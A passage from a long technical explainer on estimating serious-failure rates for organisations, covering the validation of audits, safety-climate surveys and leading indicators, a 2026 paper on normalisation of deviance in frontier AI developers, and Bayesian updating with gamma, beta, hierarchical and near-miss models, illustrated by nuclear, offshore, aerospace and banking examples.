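Williams and Hurst describe A's performance as about twice as good, but their table shows a smaller difference. With only two companies, a guess would have picked the safer one half the time. Most of the injuries apparently happened before the audit, and although the auditors had not seen the figures, the managers they interviewed may have known them. The companies had too few major accidents to compare, so the test covered only injuries.

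The difference between the two factors almost doubles the area in which planners might restrict building. In the researchers' risk calculation, a person's annual risk falls to 1 in 100,000 at 290 metres from the better-managed plant and at 400 metres from the other.

Hurst (1992) describes a related audit with weights based on a statistical analysis of plant failures. This is a good way to choose the questions, but the analysis left out plants that had not failed, so the weights lack the second number in the formula. *Measures of safety management performance and attitudes to safety* (Hurst and colleagues, 1996) compares an audit and an attitude survey with accident data at six hazardous sites in four European countries. The study includes sites chosen for reasons other than a disaster, but six sites are too few to estimate a multiplier.

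### Surveys of the workforce

A safety-climate survey measures how seriously employees think their organisation takes safety. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) compared the survey answers of 2,188 oil and gas workers with the number of leaks on 28 offshore installations. Installations with worse scores had more leaks in the 12 months after the survey, and the scores explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did. For studying serious failure, leaks are a better outcome measure than injuries because a leak can lead to an explosion.

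However, worse scores also went with more leaks in the 12 months before the survey. Those leaks may have led workers to give worse answers, and an installation with old pipes will tend to leak in both years regardless of its workers' answers. If worse scores have a correlation of 0.4 with leaks in both the year before and the year after the survey, and leaks in the two years have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, then accounting for the earlier leaks reduces the survey's correlation with later leaks to 0.22.

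An analyst who uses the survey to set the multiplier and then updates on the earlier leaks would therefore count some of the evidence twice. It is safer to use only the part of the score that past leaks do not explain, or to update only on events after the survey.

*Leading and lagging* (Payne and colleagues, 2010) used the same before-and-after design to study 7,728 employees and process-safety incident records at 62 sites of a multinational company. The number of sites matters more than the number of employees, because each site has only one incident record. With few sites, only a strong correlation will be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

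| Study | Sites | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hurst and colleagues | 6 | 0.81 |
| *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* | 28 | 0.37 |
| Payne and colleagues | 62 | 0.25 |

Small studies that report a significant result therefore tend to overstate the effect. In *Risk weighted safety culture profiling*, a safety consultant argues that correlating past incidents with present perceptions is unsound. The consultant cites Clarke's 2006 work as evidence that surveys and accidents are only weakly linked, and knows of only two studies in which a climate survey predicted later safety behaviour or losses. The offshore study is some evidence against such a broad view, because its scores were correlated with later leaks.

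A correlation can be converted into a rough multiplier. Suppose the correlation between scores and leak counts is 0.4, and half the variation in the counts is due to luck. The correlation between scores and underlying leak rates is then 0.4/√0.5 = 0.57. If a site one standard deviation worse than average has twice the typical leak rate, a score one standard deviation worse than average implies a multiplier of 2^0.57 = 1.5. Scores two standard deviations better and worse than average give multipliers of 0.46 and 2.2. Both are within the range of 1/3 to 3 suggested earlier and far from API 581's limits of 0.1 and 10.

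### Minor injuries and rare disasters

Williams and Hurst justified their use of injury data by citing Heinrich's triangle, a 1931 theory that fewer minor accidents should mean fewer major ones. Thorsen and Njå (2014) report in *Monitoring major accident risk in offshore oil and gas activities* that many researchers now reject it. They point out that the organisations involved in the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the 1998 Longford accident in Australia and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout all had excellent injury records beforehand.

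Most injuries at a refinery have little to do with explosions. Suppose a refinery has 100 injuries a year, 95 from falls, vehicles and hand tools and 5 from leaks and small fires. A campaign on footwear and ladders halves the first group, while cuts to maintenance double the second. The total falls to about 58, which looks like a great improvement even though injuries from leaks and fires have doubled.

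The systems that prevent explosions can deteriorate with little warning. Unlike a broken pump, a broken shutdown valve doesn't stop production, so the fault goes unnoticed until someone tests the valve or needs it. For this reason, Markert, Duijm and Thommesen (2013) argue in *Modelling of Safety Barriers Including Human and Organisational Factors* that such barriers need extra attention from management.

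The three disasters show that a good injury record doesn't guarantee safety. They can't show that it is useless as an indicator, because companies without disasters may have had even better records. In a fairer test, Thorsen compared injury and fatality rates at some of the world's largest oil and gas companies between 2008 and 2011 and found no correlation. But a few accidents can determine a company's fatality rate over four years, so a real relationship would be hard to detect. With ten companies, for example, only a correlation above 0.63 would be significant. On this evidence, an analyst has no good reason to estimate a lower rate of explosions for a company with few injuries.

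Thorsen and Njå recommend 16 leading indicators, which are meant to change before the risk does. They include overdue maintenance on safety-critical equipment, test failures of that equipment, staff turnover and the number of permits for work that could cause a fire. The researchers chose the indicators from accident reports, earlier research and interviews with 12 staff at one oil company, and none fully met all five of their criteria for a good indicator. They did not check whether installations with worse values later had more accidents, so the indicators are plausible but their effect on the multiplier is unknown.

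### NASA's test on the Titan IV

Williams, Ross and Nieberding (2019), in *Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, propose a method for scoring a rocket programme before its first flight. They scored 21 past failures from 0 to 1 on each of 12 root causes, such as insufficient testing and poor communication. The totals ranged from 0.10 to 6.25. An analyst scores the new programme in the same way and calculates:

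predicted probability = past failures with a lower score / 359 past launches

They tested this on the Centaur G-Prime, an upper stage developed for the space shuttle in the 1980s. The US Air Force flew it on the Titan IV rocket from 1994 to 2003. Using design reviews from 1983 and a later history of the programme, they gave it a total score of 4.20, including 0.90 for poor communication between two NASA centres. Sixteen past failures had lower scores, so the prediction was 16/359, or 4.46 per cent. The stage flew 16 times. One rocket failed before the Centaur could operate, and one of the other 15 flights failed, a rate of 6.67 per cent.

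Williams and colleagues call this reasonable agreement, but one failure in 15 flights is compatible with a failure probability anywhere from 0.3 to 28 per cent (90 per cent confidence interval), so almost any prediction of a few per cent would have agreed. However badly a programme scores, the formula cannot give more than 21/359, or 5.85 per cent, which is the overall failure rate in the data. An analyst who ignored the scores and used that rate would have made a slightly better prediction. The Titan failure was also one of the 21 failures in the data, although removing all Titan IV flights with the Centaur only changes the prediction to 4.37 per cent.

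The scores also pointed to the wrong causes. The programme's assessment gave software a score of 0, but the 1999 failure happened because someone entered a wrong constant in the flight software and nobody caught it. Williams and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a change of organisation. By 1999, the Air Force had taken over from NASA, and Lockheed Martin had bought the business that built the stage. An analyst should therefore date every score and reassess the organisation after a merger or major reorganisation.

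A more basic fault is that the researchers scored only failures and gave all 338 successful launches a score of zero. They acknowledge that the successes' actual scores would have been higher. Five failures scored above 4.20, but the method can't show how many successes would have done so. If 1 per cent of the successes had, 60 per cent of launches with such scores would have failed. The failure rate would be 13 per cent if 10 per cent of the successes had scored that high, and 5 per cent if 30 per cent had.

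Williams and colleagues say that scoring all 338 successful launches would take considerable effort, but a random sample of 50 or 60 would be a good start. They name hindsight as perhaps their method's greatest vulnerability, since a decision can look obviously wrong only because the rocket was lost. The scorers should therefore not know which launches failed. The test shows that assessors can score a whole programme and get a plausible figure, but it provides almost no evidence that programmes with higher scores fail more often.

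### Organisations that follow every rule

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. Normalisation of deviance means that people gradually come to accept an unsafe practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers openly recorded damage to the booster seals, but each safe flight made the next one easier to approve. Supporters of a launch had once had to prove that it was safe, but when some engineers opposed the final launch, they had to prove that it was unsafe.

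The paper identifies four causes of drift:

- pressure to deliver
- false confidence from past success
- organisational structures that keep warnings from reaching decision-makers
- overseers who lose their independence

Barkett and colleagues find all four in frontier AI companies, which define and carry out many of the safety evaluations that are supposed to restrain them.

If this is right, a drifting organisation could score very well on an indicator that counts completed reviews or evaluations. An assessor would learn more by asking how often reviews had delayed a release, who could overrule them, and whether staff had to prove that the product was safe or that it was dangerous.

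The evidence that drift leads to disaster is much weaker than the evidence that drift occurs. Barkett and colleagues study *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". Estimating a multiplier would require similar studies of organisations that faced the same pressures without a disaster. Even a drifting organisation may succeed most of the time. Williams and colleagues associate normalisation of deviance with both space shuttle disasters, but those were two of the shuttle's 135 flights.

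The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in every industry examined, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. This makes drift more credible as a general danger but less useful for comparing organisations. If 90 per cent of failed organisations and 85 per cent of all organisations had drifted, the multiplier for drift would be only 1.06. A weakness that every AI developer shares should therefore be counted in the generic rate.

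Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish drift from learning. If a company is learning, changes to its safety policies should follow new information about safety. If it is drifting, the changes should follow competitors' moves and make the policies more permissive. Unlike studies of disasters, this method lets an assessor classify the changes before any serious failure occurs. Classifying them may be hard in practice, because a competitor's new model can also bring new information about safety. The classifications would still need to be compared with later failures before they could justify a multiplier.

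### When a good score brings rewards

An organisation that wants a good score to reduce its insurance premium or satisfy a regulator can get one by managing risk better or by improving only the indicator. Suppose a site has 20 injuries a year and reports 16 of them. Its managers then introduce a bonus for low injury rates, and workers report only 10. Reported injuries fall by 38 per cent although the site is no safer, and an honest competitor looks worse by comparison.

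James (2023), in a study of safety climate offshore, warns that a target of zero accidents may lead to this kind of under-reporting, especially when safety performance is rewarded. By contrast, the ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, states that incentive programmes reduce accident losses and usually save more than they cost. Both effects could occur at the same site. Comparing minor injuries with injuries that are difficult to hide, such as those that need hospital treatment, can help separate the two. If only the minor injuries fall, under-reporting is a likely explanation.

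Thorsen and Njå include resistance to manipulation among their five criteria, and some of their indicators meet it better than others. A manager can reduce the number of overdue safety actions by marking them complete. Average experience on an installation is harder to fake, because payroll records show it and the main way to raise it is to keep experienced staff.

Unannounced inspections are harder to prepare for. If a shutdown valve is out of order on 30 per cent of days, a site that knows the date of an inspection can repair it in time. A single surprise visit has a 30 per cent chance of finding the fault, and five widely spaced visits have an 83 per cent chance of finding it at least once. Inspectors also need to be free to report what they find. For AI, Barkett and colleagues recommend outside evaluators who don't depend on the developer's cooperation for access and aren't funded by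 the developer.

A multiplier that was once accurate can also become inaccurate when organisations are rewarded for scoring well on the indicator. An indicator may predict failures well while nobody has a reason to manipulate it, then stop predicting them once insurers use it to set premiums. The analyst should therefore keep checking the indicator against outcomes after it comes into use.

### A study that could settle the question

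In a convincing study, researchers would score many organisations and give the scores to a third party before the outcomes were known. People who had not seen the scores would then count serious failures at every organisation, using one definition and one measure of exposure. The researchers would check whether the scores improved on predictions based only on the generic rate and each organisation's past record.

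Testing whether indicators predict serious failure is difficult mainly because it requires data on many failures. Suppose the average organisation has 0.04 serious failures a year, and researchers split the organisations into a better-scoring half and a worse-scoring half. The table gives the approximate study size needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in failure rates between the halves at the 5 per cent significance level.

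| True ratio of failure rates | Failures needed | Organisation-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 195 | 4,900 |
| 2 | 70 | 1,750 |
| 3 | 30 | 750 |

If the worse-scoring half of organisations fails twice as often as the other half, a ten-year study would need 175 organisations to detect the difference. In an industry of only ten companies, the study would take 175 years. Scoring past years from old documents would be quicker, but the scorers would have to be unaware of what happened next, and the sample would have to include organisations that did not fail.

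The study should also estimate how far to shrink the multipliers towards 1, for example by raising each one to a power *k* chosen to fit the observed failures. A *k* of 1 would leave the multipliers unchanged, and lower values would mean they had overstated the differences in risk, down to 0 if they had no predictive value. In Williams and Hurst's comparison, the predicted ratio was 1.9 and the observed ratio was 1.4, so *k* was about 0.5. The same value would narrow API 581's range of 0.1 to 10 to about 0.32 to 3.2. That comparison covered only two companies and the wrong kind of accident, so it illustrates the calculation but does not establish what *k* should be.

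A study of more frequent events can be smaller, and Norway's offshore industry already collects suitable data. *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors (hydrocarbon leaks)* (Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues, 2010) describes data from 1996 onwards on events that could lead to major accidents, as reported to the authorities. Since 2002, the data have also included the condition of safety barriers and a survey of all offshore employees about their working environment, organisational culture and perceived risk. Researchers can use such data to test whether survey scores predict later leaks after accounting for earlier ones.

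The multiplier for leaks may still be too small to use for disasters. If poor management doubles the number of leaks and also doubles the chance that the barriers fail to contain each one, it makes disasters four times as frequent. The researchers would therefore need to estimate both effects.

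## Updating on an organisation's own failures

Since the evidence for multipliers is thin, the analyst needs the organisation's own record to correct the starting estimate. The strength of the prior determines how quickly that record changes the estimate. A dangerous organisation's estimated probability of failure will stay low through several failures if the prior is too strong, while a prior that is too weak will make a well-run organisation look alarming after one unlucky year.

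### Failures over time and failures per attempt

Failures over time call for the gamma update given at the beginning. For failures per attempt, such as launches, the analyst uses a beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1. Its density at a failure probability p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). The probability of x failures in n independent attempts is proportional to p^x × (1 − p)^(n−x). Multiplying the two adds the exponents:

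posterior density ∝ p^(α+x−1) × (1 − p)^(β+n−x−1)

This is another beta distribution, in which the failures have gone into α and the successes into β.

| | Failures over time | Failures per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Gamma (a, b) | Beta (α, β) |
| Record | x failures in exposure T | x failures in n attempts |
| Posterior | Gamma (a + x, b + T) | Beta (α + x, β + n − x) |
| Posterior mean | (a + x)/(b + T) | (α + x)/(α + β + n) |
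| Prior strength | b | α + β |
| Weight of the record | T/(b + T) | n/(α + β + n) |

The weights come from splitting the posterior mean into two parts:

(a + x)/(b + T) = [b/(b + T)] × (a/b) + [T/(b + T)] × (x/T)

The first part is the prior mean times its weight, and the second is the observed frequency times its weight. The same step works for the beta distribution.

In the rocket example from the section on reference classes, similar flights amounted to 4 failures in 20 after weighting. This gives a beta prior with α = 4 and β = 16, and a mean of 20 per cent. If the rocket then fails once in three flights, the mean rises to 5/23, or 22 per cent. If all three flights succeed, it falls to 4/23, or 17 per cent. The rocket's own record has 13 per cent of the weight after three flights and half after twenty, so the reference class loses influence gradually, whereas the FAA's 2005 method dropped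 it after the second flight.

The analyst should fix the period of the record before looking at when the failures happened, because otherwise anyone with an interest in the answer can pick a starting date that suits them. Suppose the prior is gamma (1.5, 25) and the organisation's only failure in ten years happened two years ago. The full record gives 2.5/35 = 0.071 failures a year. Counting only the last three years gives 2.5/28 = 0.089, and counting only the time since the failure gives 1.5/27 = 0.056.

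### Two priors with the same mean

The first prior below comes from the opening example. The second has the same mean, 0.06 failures a year, but a third of the strength.

| | Gamma (1.5, 25) | Gamma (0.5, 8.33) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean before the record | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Central 90% before the record | 0.007 to 0.156 | 0.0002 to 0.230 |
| Mean after no failure in 3 years | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Mean after one failure in 3 years | 0.089 | 0.132 |
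| Central 90% after one failure | 0.020 to 0.198 | 0.016 to 0.345 |

A single failure more than doubles the weaker prior's estimate. Whatever the length of the record, the estimate after one failure is (a + 1)/a times the estimate after none. That ratio is 1.7 for a shape of 1.5 and 3 for a shape of 0.5, so by choosing the shape, the analyst decides in advance how much the first failure will matter. The choice of shape matters less as the record grows. After five failures in 50 years, the two estimates would be 0.087 and 0.094.

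Nuclear analysts often use the second kind of prior, which they call the constrained noninformative prior. It starts from the Jeffreys prior for a rate, which has a shape of 0.5 and an exposure of zero, and therefore no mean. The constrained version keeps the shape but sets the exposure to 0.5/0.06 = 8.33 years, so that the mean equals the industry's figure of 0.06 a year. An analyst who trusts the industry average but has no idea how far a particular plant departs from it can use this prior without choosing an arbitrary strength for it.

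### Choosing the strength

The strength of the prior should depend on how much failure rates differ between organisations. A common mistake is to base it on the amount of data behind the industry average. Suppose an industry has had 80 serious failures in 2,000 organisation-years. Its average rate is then quite certain, at 0.04 a year. But with a gamma (80, 2000) prior for a single organisation, one failure in three years would raise the estimated rate only to 81/2003 = 0.0404, because this prior implies that every organisation has almost exactly the average rate.

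If the analyst can estimate that spread, the shape follows from it:

a = (mean/standard deviation)²

The standard deviation here is that of the true rates among organisations that would receive the same starting estimate. A standard deviation of 80 per cent of the mean gives a value for a of about 1.6, close to the first prior above, while 140 per cent gives about 0.5, as in the second. Good organisational indicators leave less unexplained variation and so justify a stronger prior, but given the weak results of the validation studies, it would be rash to assume that they reduce it much.

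If there is no estimate of the spread, the analyst can ask an expert how an imagined result would change their estimate of the rate. For example, the expert puts the rate at 0.06 a year and says that one failure in the first year would raise it to 0.10. Then (a + 1)/(b + 1) = 0.10 and a = 0.06b, which gives a strength b of 22.5 years and a shape a of 1.35. Asking about a second imaginary record, such as ten years without a failure, is a useful check. These parameters give a rate of 0.042 after that record, and if the expert finds that figure absurd, their answers are inconsistent.

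Specialists can disagree even about priors meant to be weak. An American reactor owners' group used what it called weakly informed priors to estimate failure rates for portable emergency equipment. Idaho National Laboratory reviewed the group's draft for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It repeated the calculations, compared the results with those from two constrained noninformative priors, and identified several issues.

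Picard and Vander Wiel, in *Accommodating Uncertainty in Prior Distributions*, point out that Bayesian methods assume one precisely defined distribution sums up what was known beforehand. They say this assumption is often false, particularly for informative priors, and that it affects how precise the results appear. An analyst who can't decide between the two priors above could give each a weight of one half. One failure in three years then gives an estimate of 0.109, and no failures give 0.049. The update also shifts the weights slightly towards whichever prior made the record more likely, but three years is far too short a record to show which prior had the right strength.

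### When the record contradicts the prior

The formulas give an answer even if the record makes no sense under the prior, so the analyst should check before updating. The check asks how probable a record at least this bad was, averaged over all the rates in the prior. For a gamma prior, the probability of exactly x failures is:

P(x) = [Γ(a + x)/(Γ(a) × x!)] × [b/(b + T)]^a × [T/(b + T)]^x

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With the gamma (1.5, 25) prior, the chance of at least one failure in three years is 16 per cent, of at least two 2.1 per cent, and of at least three 0.3 per cent. One failure is therefore no reason to doubt the prior, two are a reason to recheck it, and three mean that something is probably wrong with it.

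After three failures in three years, this prior still gives an estimate of only 4.5/28 = 0.161 a year. If that were the true rate, the chance of three or more failures in that time would have been 1.3 per cent. The estimate is a compromise between the prior and the record, and neither supports it well.

The analyst should first check the inputs for mistakes. The organisation may have reported events too minor to meet the definition, or it may have begun a more dangerous activity and no longer belong in its reference class. Changing the prior only because the result looks wrong would count the record twice. It is better to allow for badly run organisations from the start by using a mixture of two gamma distributions as the prior. Suppose 95 per cent of the weight goes to a gamma (1.5, 30) prior for ordinary organisations, with a mean of 0.05, and 5 per cent to a gamma (1.5, 6) prior for badly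 run ones, with a mean of 0.25. The overall mean is still 0.06.

| Failures in 3 years | Gamma (1.5, 25) | Gamma (0.5, 8.33) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.089 | 0.132 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.193 |
| 3 | 0.161 | 0.309 | 0.362 |

One failure changes the mixture's estimate about as much as it changes the stronger prior's, since it could easily be bad luck. By the third failure, the probability that the organisation is bad has risen from 5 to 62 per cent, and the estimate exceeds that of the weaker prior. The drawback is that someone has to decide how common bad organisations are and how bad they are, usually with little evidence.

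### False alarms and missed problems at nuclear plants

American nuclear analysts routinely combine the two sources of data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook on parameter estimation, NUREG/CR-6823, sets out the gamma and beta updates, which start from an industry distribution as the prior and update it with the plant's own record. The calculation for lost offsite power in the opening section follows this pattern.

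The commission also uses such estimates to decide which plants need more attention. Its Mitigating Systems Performance Index tracks equipment meant to limit an accident, such as emergency generators and pumps. The index combines a plant's operating data with its risk model and industry baselines, according to *Optimization of Mitigating System Performance Index to Improve Nuclear Power Plant Safety*. Before relying on the index, the commission had Dube, Atwood and colleagues independently check the results for a group of pilot plants (*Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results*, 2005).

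Any index of this kind can flag a sound plant or miss a bad one. A simplified version with invented thresholds shows why both errors are hard to avoid. Suppose generators across the industry fail to start 0.5 per cent of the time, and the regulator represents this with a beta (0.5, 99.5) prior. A plant starts its generators 75 times, and the regulator raises an alarm if the posterior mean exceeds 1 per cent, twice the industry figure. The posterior mean is 1.5/175 = 0.86 per cent after one failure and 1.4 per cent after two, so the second failure triggers the alarm.

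| Alarm raised at | Sound plants flagged (true probability 0.5%) | Bad plants missed (true probability 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | 31% | 22% |
| Second failure | 5.5% | 56% |
| Third failure | 0.6% | 81% |

The regulator would flag five or six of every 100 sound plants and miss more than half of those whose generators were four times as unreliable. For a fixed number of starts, a different prior would only move the alarm to another row of the table, but a longer record would help. With 300 starts, the same 1 per cent threshold triggers the alarm at the fourth failure, which flags 6.5 per cent of sound plants and misses only 15 per cent of bad ones.

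The real index involves the same conflict. The commission originally designed its performance limits to keep false alarms low, and analysts have criticised the constrained noninformative prior for responding too slowly to sparse data. Under this prior, the first failure can at most triple the estimate, which is a small increase if some plants are ten or twenty times worse than average.

Serious failures of a whole organisation are harder to monitor because so few occur. If a typical organisation averages 0.06 serious failures a year and a bad one averages 0.24, an alarm triggered by any such failure within a three-year period would flag 16 per cent of typical organisations and miss 49 per cent of bad ones.

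### What a clean record proves

An organisation with no failures has an observed rate of zero, which nobody should take as its true rate. The record does put a limit on how high the rate could plausibly be. The upper 95 per cent limit for a failure probability is the value at which a clean record in n attempts would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0, so p is close to 3/n for more than about 30 attempts, which is known as the rule of three. For failures over time, the limit is 3/T.

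| Years without a failure | Upper 95% limit (3/T) | Mean from gamma (1.5, 25) | Mean from gamma (0.5, 8.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.043 | 0.027 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| 75 | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.006 |

At this level, ten years without a failure rule out only rates above 0.30 a year, more than seven times the generic rate of 0.04. An organisation would need 75 such years to show from its record alone that it was no worse than average. The Bayesian estimates fall much sooner because the prior makes very high rates unlikely. Each estimate halves once the failure-free record is as long as the prior strength, which takes 25 years with the first prior and just over eight with the second.

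The limit, 3/T, isn't an estimate of the failure rate, and using it to rank organisations that have never failed would only rank them by age. A two-year-old company would score five times worse than a ten-year-old one, although neither had ever failed.

The rule also needs independent trials. If a company runs an AI agent a million times without a serious failure, the rule gives an upper limit of three in a million per run, but only for similar runs. If every run used the same model on routine tasks, the results provide very little evidence about an unusual task that would cause a failure every time.

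### Loans that rarely default

Banks have worked on this problem for years, because regulators expect them to estimate a probability of default even for groups of borrowers that have hardly ever failed to repay. *Default estimation for low-default portfolios* (Kiefer, 2009) argues that no amount of data processing can make up for the shortage of past defaults. It proposes adding expert opinion, expressed formally as a prior.

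Suppose a bank has 200 loans of one kind and none defaulted last year. An expert expects a default probability of about 1 per cent and sees a 5 per cent chance that it exceeds 3 per cent. A beta (1, 99) prior matches both estimates, and updating on the year without defaults lowers its mean to 1/300, or 0.33 per cent. The table compares this result with those from methods that use no expert judgement, for the 200 loans and for a group of three.

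| Method | No defaults in 200 | No defaults in 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0% | 0% |
| Mean from the Jeffreys prior | 0.25% | 12.5% |
| Mean from a uniform prior | 0.50% | 20% |
| Mean from the expert's prior | 0.33% | 0.97% |
| Upper 95% limit | 1.5% | 63% |

For 200 loans, the three priors give similar answers. For three loans, the supposedly neutral priors imply that one in eight or one in five will default, a rate no banker would believe for such borrowers. Both priors have a mean of 50 per cent, and three observations are too few to bring the estimate down to a realistic level. An organisation with a three-year record also has only three observations, so its assessor needs an informative prior.

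*Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* describes how many banks estimate default probabilities with upper confidence limits, but their staff often debate, among themselves or with supervisors, which confidence level to use. With no defaults in 200 loans, the upper limit on the default probability is 0.35 per cent at 50 per cent confidence and 2.3 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. The paper suggests using the posterior mean from a uniform prior, because it needs no confidence level.

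It also shows that, if defaults are independent, the confidence limits are Bayesian limits with a prior slightly more cautious than the uniform one, so using them does not avoid the choice of a prior. With no defaults in n loans, a uniform prior gives a beta (1, n + 1) posterior. The usual upper limit is the 95th percentile of a beta (1, n) distribution, which is the posterior that a uniform prior would give with one fewer repaid loan.

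Credit analysts also use the order of their rating grades. Suppose there are 50 loans in grade A, the safest, 100 in grade B and 50 in grade C, and none has defaulted. Loans in B and C are at least as risky as those in A, so all 200 count as evidence about A. The upper limits on the probability of default are then 1.5 per cent for A, 2.0 per cent for B, based on the loans in B and C, and 5.8 per cent for C, based on its own loans alone. An assessor could do the same with organisations graded by their indicators, but only if the grades rank them by risk, which nobody has established for most organisational indicators.

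Defaults cluster in recessions, so a single year without defaults is weaker evidence of a low long-run default rate. Suppose the default rate is half its long-run average in three years out of four and 2.5 times the average in the fourth. The 200 loans may have avoided default because the year was a good one, so the upper limit for the long-run average rises from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. Economists have extended the expert-prior approach to correlated defaults for this reason. Estimates for organisations that share suppliers, software or an industry boom need the same correction.

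### Estimating the spread between organisations

A hierarchical model estimates the prior from the organisations' records rather than from the analyst's judgement. It assumes that each organisation has its own failure rate and that these rates follow a common distribution, such as a gamma distribution with unknown parameters a and b. The model estimates a and b from all the organisations' records, then uses each organisation's own record to update the estimate of its rate.

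The spread shows up as extra variation in the counts. If every organisation had the same rate, the variance of their counts would be about equal to the mean count, m, as it is for any Poisson variable. Real differences between organisations add to it:

variance of counts = m + m²/a

Suppose 20 companies have each operated for ten years and have had 12 serious failures between them. The mean is 0.6 failures per company and, with the failures distributed as in the table, the variance is 0.78. The variance exceeds the mean by 0.18, so the shape is 0.6²/0.18 = 2.0. The average rate is 0.06 failures per company per year, so the prior strength is 2.0/0.06, or about 33 years.

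| Failures in 10 years | Companies | Observed rate | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.00 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.092 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.115 |

The model pulls every company's estimate strongly towards the average. It raises the estimates for the twelve with clean records. It lowers the estimate for the one with three failures, because a company with the worst record out of 20 has usually had bad luck as well as a high rate. The model would pull the estimate less for a company with a longer record, because luck evens out over time. A company with 12 failures in 40 years would have the same observed rate of 0.30, but its estimate would be 0.19.

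The model can include organisational indicators by multiplying each organisation's exposure by its multiplier. Ten years at a company with a multiplier of 1.5 then count as 15 typical years. The remaining spread in failure rates between organisations is the part the indicators don't explain. If including the indicators doesn't reduce that spread, the multipliers aren't capturing the differences between organisations.

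In the two-stage version of the method, the analyst first estimates a and b from industry data and then updates on the organisation's own record. If the industry data include that organisation, its record is counted twice. In the example, leaving the company with three failures out of the industry data more than halves its estimate, from 0.115 to 0.053. The other 19 companies have a mean count of 0.474 and a variance of 0.485, barely more than chance alone would produce, so the shape rises to 19 and the prior strength to about 400 years.

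Almost all the evidence that these companies differ therefore came from one of them. That evidence was weak to begin with, because a standard test shows that 20 companies with identical rates would vary at least as much about one time in six. A full hierarchical analysis treats a and b as uncertain too, by giving them their own prior, and uses every record once. Its results therefore include the uncertainty about the spread, which a single best estimate of a and b leaves out.

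### Fewer than ten organisations

With a small group, the estimated spread can be far from the true spread. Suppose seven organisations have ten years of records each, and their true failure rates follow the gamma (1.5, 25) distribution. In about half of such groups, the failure counts would vary no more than chance alone predicts. The formula above would then give a spread of zero, and every organisation would get the group's average rate, whatever its own record.

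In other groups, the formula exaggerates the spread. If the seven organisations have three failures in total, the result depends on which organisations had them. The table compares the single best estimate of the spread with a simple version of the full analysis, which fixes the average rate at 0.06 and starts by treating a narrow spread (a = 5) and a wide one (a = 0.5) as equally likely.

| Where the three failures happened | Best estimate: organisations with failures, others | Full analysis: organisations with failures, others |
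|---|---|---|
| One each at three organisations | 0.043, 0.043 | 0.070, 0.046 |
| All three at one organisation | 0.214, 0.014 | 0.170, 0.033 |

Using only the best estimate of the spread makes the organisations either identical or different by a factor of 15, depending on three events. The full analysis gives more moderate ratios of about 1.5 and 5. These estimates still depend noticeably on the starting belief about the spread, because three failures at one organisation raise the probability of the wide spread only from 50 to 80 per cent.

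Seven organisations observed for ten years provide 70 organisation-years of data on the average failure rate, but only seven noisy counts, most of which will be zero, for estimating how much the rate varies between organisations. With so few organisations, the analyst does better to take this spread from a larger industry, or to ask experts how much the best and worst organisations differ, and then use the group's records mainly to adjust the average.

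## Using near misses and allowing for change

An organisation without serious failures may still have had a leak that did not catch fire, or a fault that someone found just in time. Near misses like these are more common than serious failures, so even a short record may contain several. The analyst can use them by splitting the failure rate into two parts:

serious-failure rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss escalates

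For this calculation, the count of near misses includes any that escalated. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* takes this approach to reactors, treating the worst accidents as the few incidents that escalated and updating its failure rates as incidents accumulate. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) uses simulations to compare several other ways of estimating accident frequencies from near misses.

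### Two updates instead of one

The near-miss rate gets a gamma prior and the chance of escalation gets a beta prior. Suppose the priors are gamma (1, 1), with a mean of one near miss a year, and beta (1, 19), with a mean of 5 per cent. The starting estimate is then 1 × 0.05 = 0.050 serious failures a year.

Over the next two years, the organisation has four near misses and none escalates. The near-miss rate now has a gamma (5, 3) distribution, with a mean of 1.67 a year, and the chance of escalation has a beta (1, 23) distribution, with a mean of 4.2 per cent. The product of the two means is 0.069, so the estimate has risen even though nothing serious has happened. With only one near miss, it would have fallen to 0.032.

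| Near misses in 2 years, none escalating | Near-miss rate per year | Chance of escalation | Serious failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 5.0% | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 4.8% | 0.032 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.5% | 0.045 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 4.2% | 0.069 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 3.6% | 0.107 |

An analyst who started from a gamma (1, 20) prior, which has the same mean, and counted only serious failures would get 0.045 in every row. Near misses mainly show how often trouble starts. After four of them, the central 90 per cent range for the chance that trouble escalates still runs from 0.2 to 12 per cent.

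Multiplying the mean near-miss rate by the mean chance of escalation is correct only if the rate and the chance are independent. Learning that an organisation has many near misses should not change the analyst's estimate of how well it stops them from escalating. The calculation also assumes that every near miss has the same chance of escalating, whatever happened to the others.

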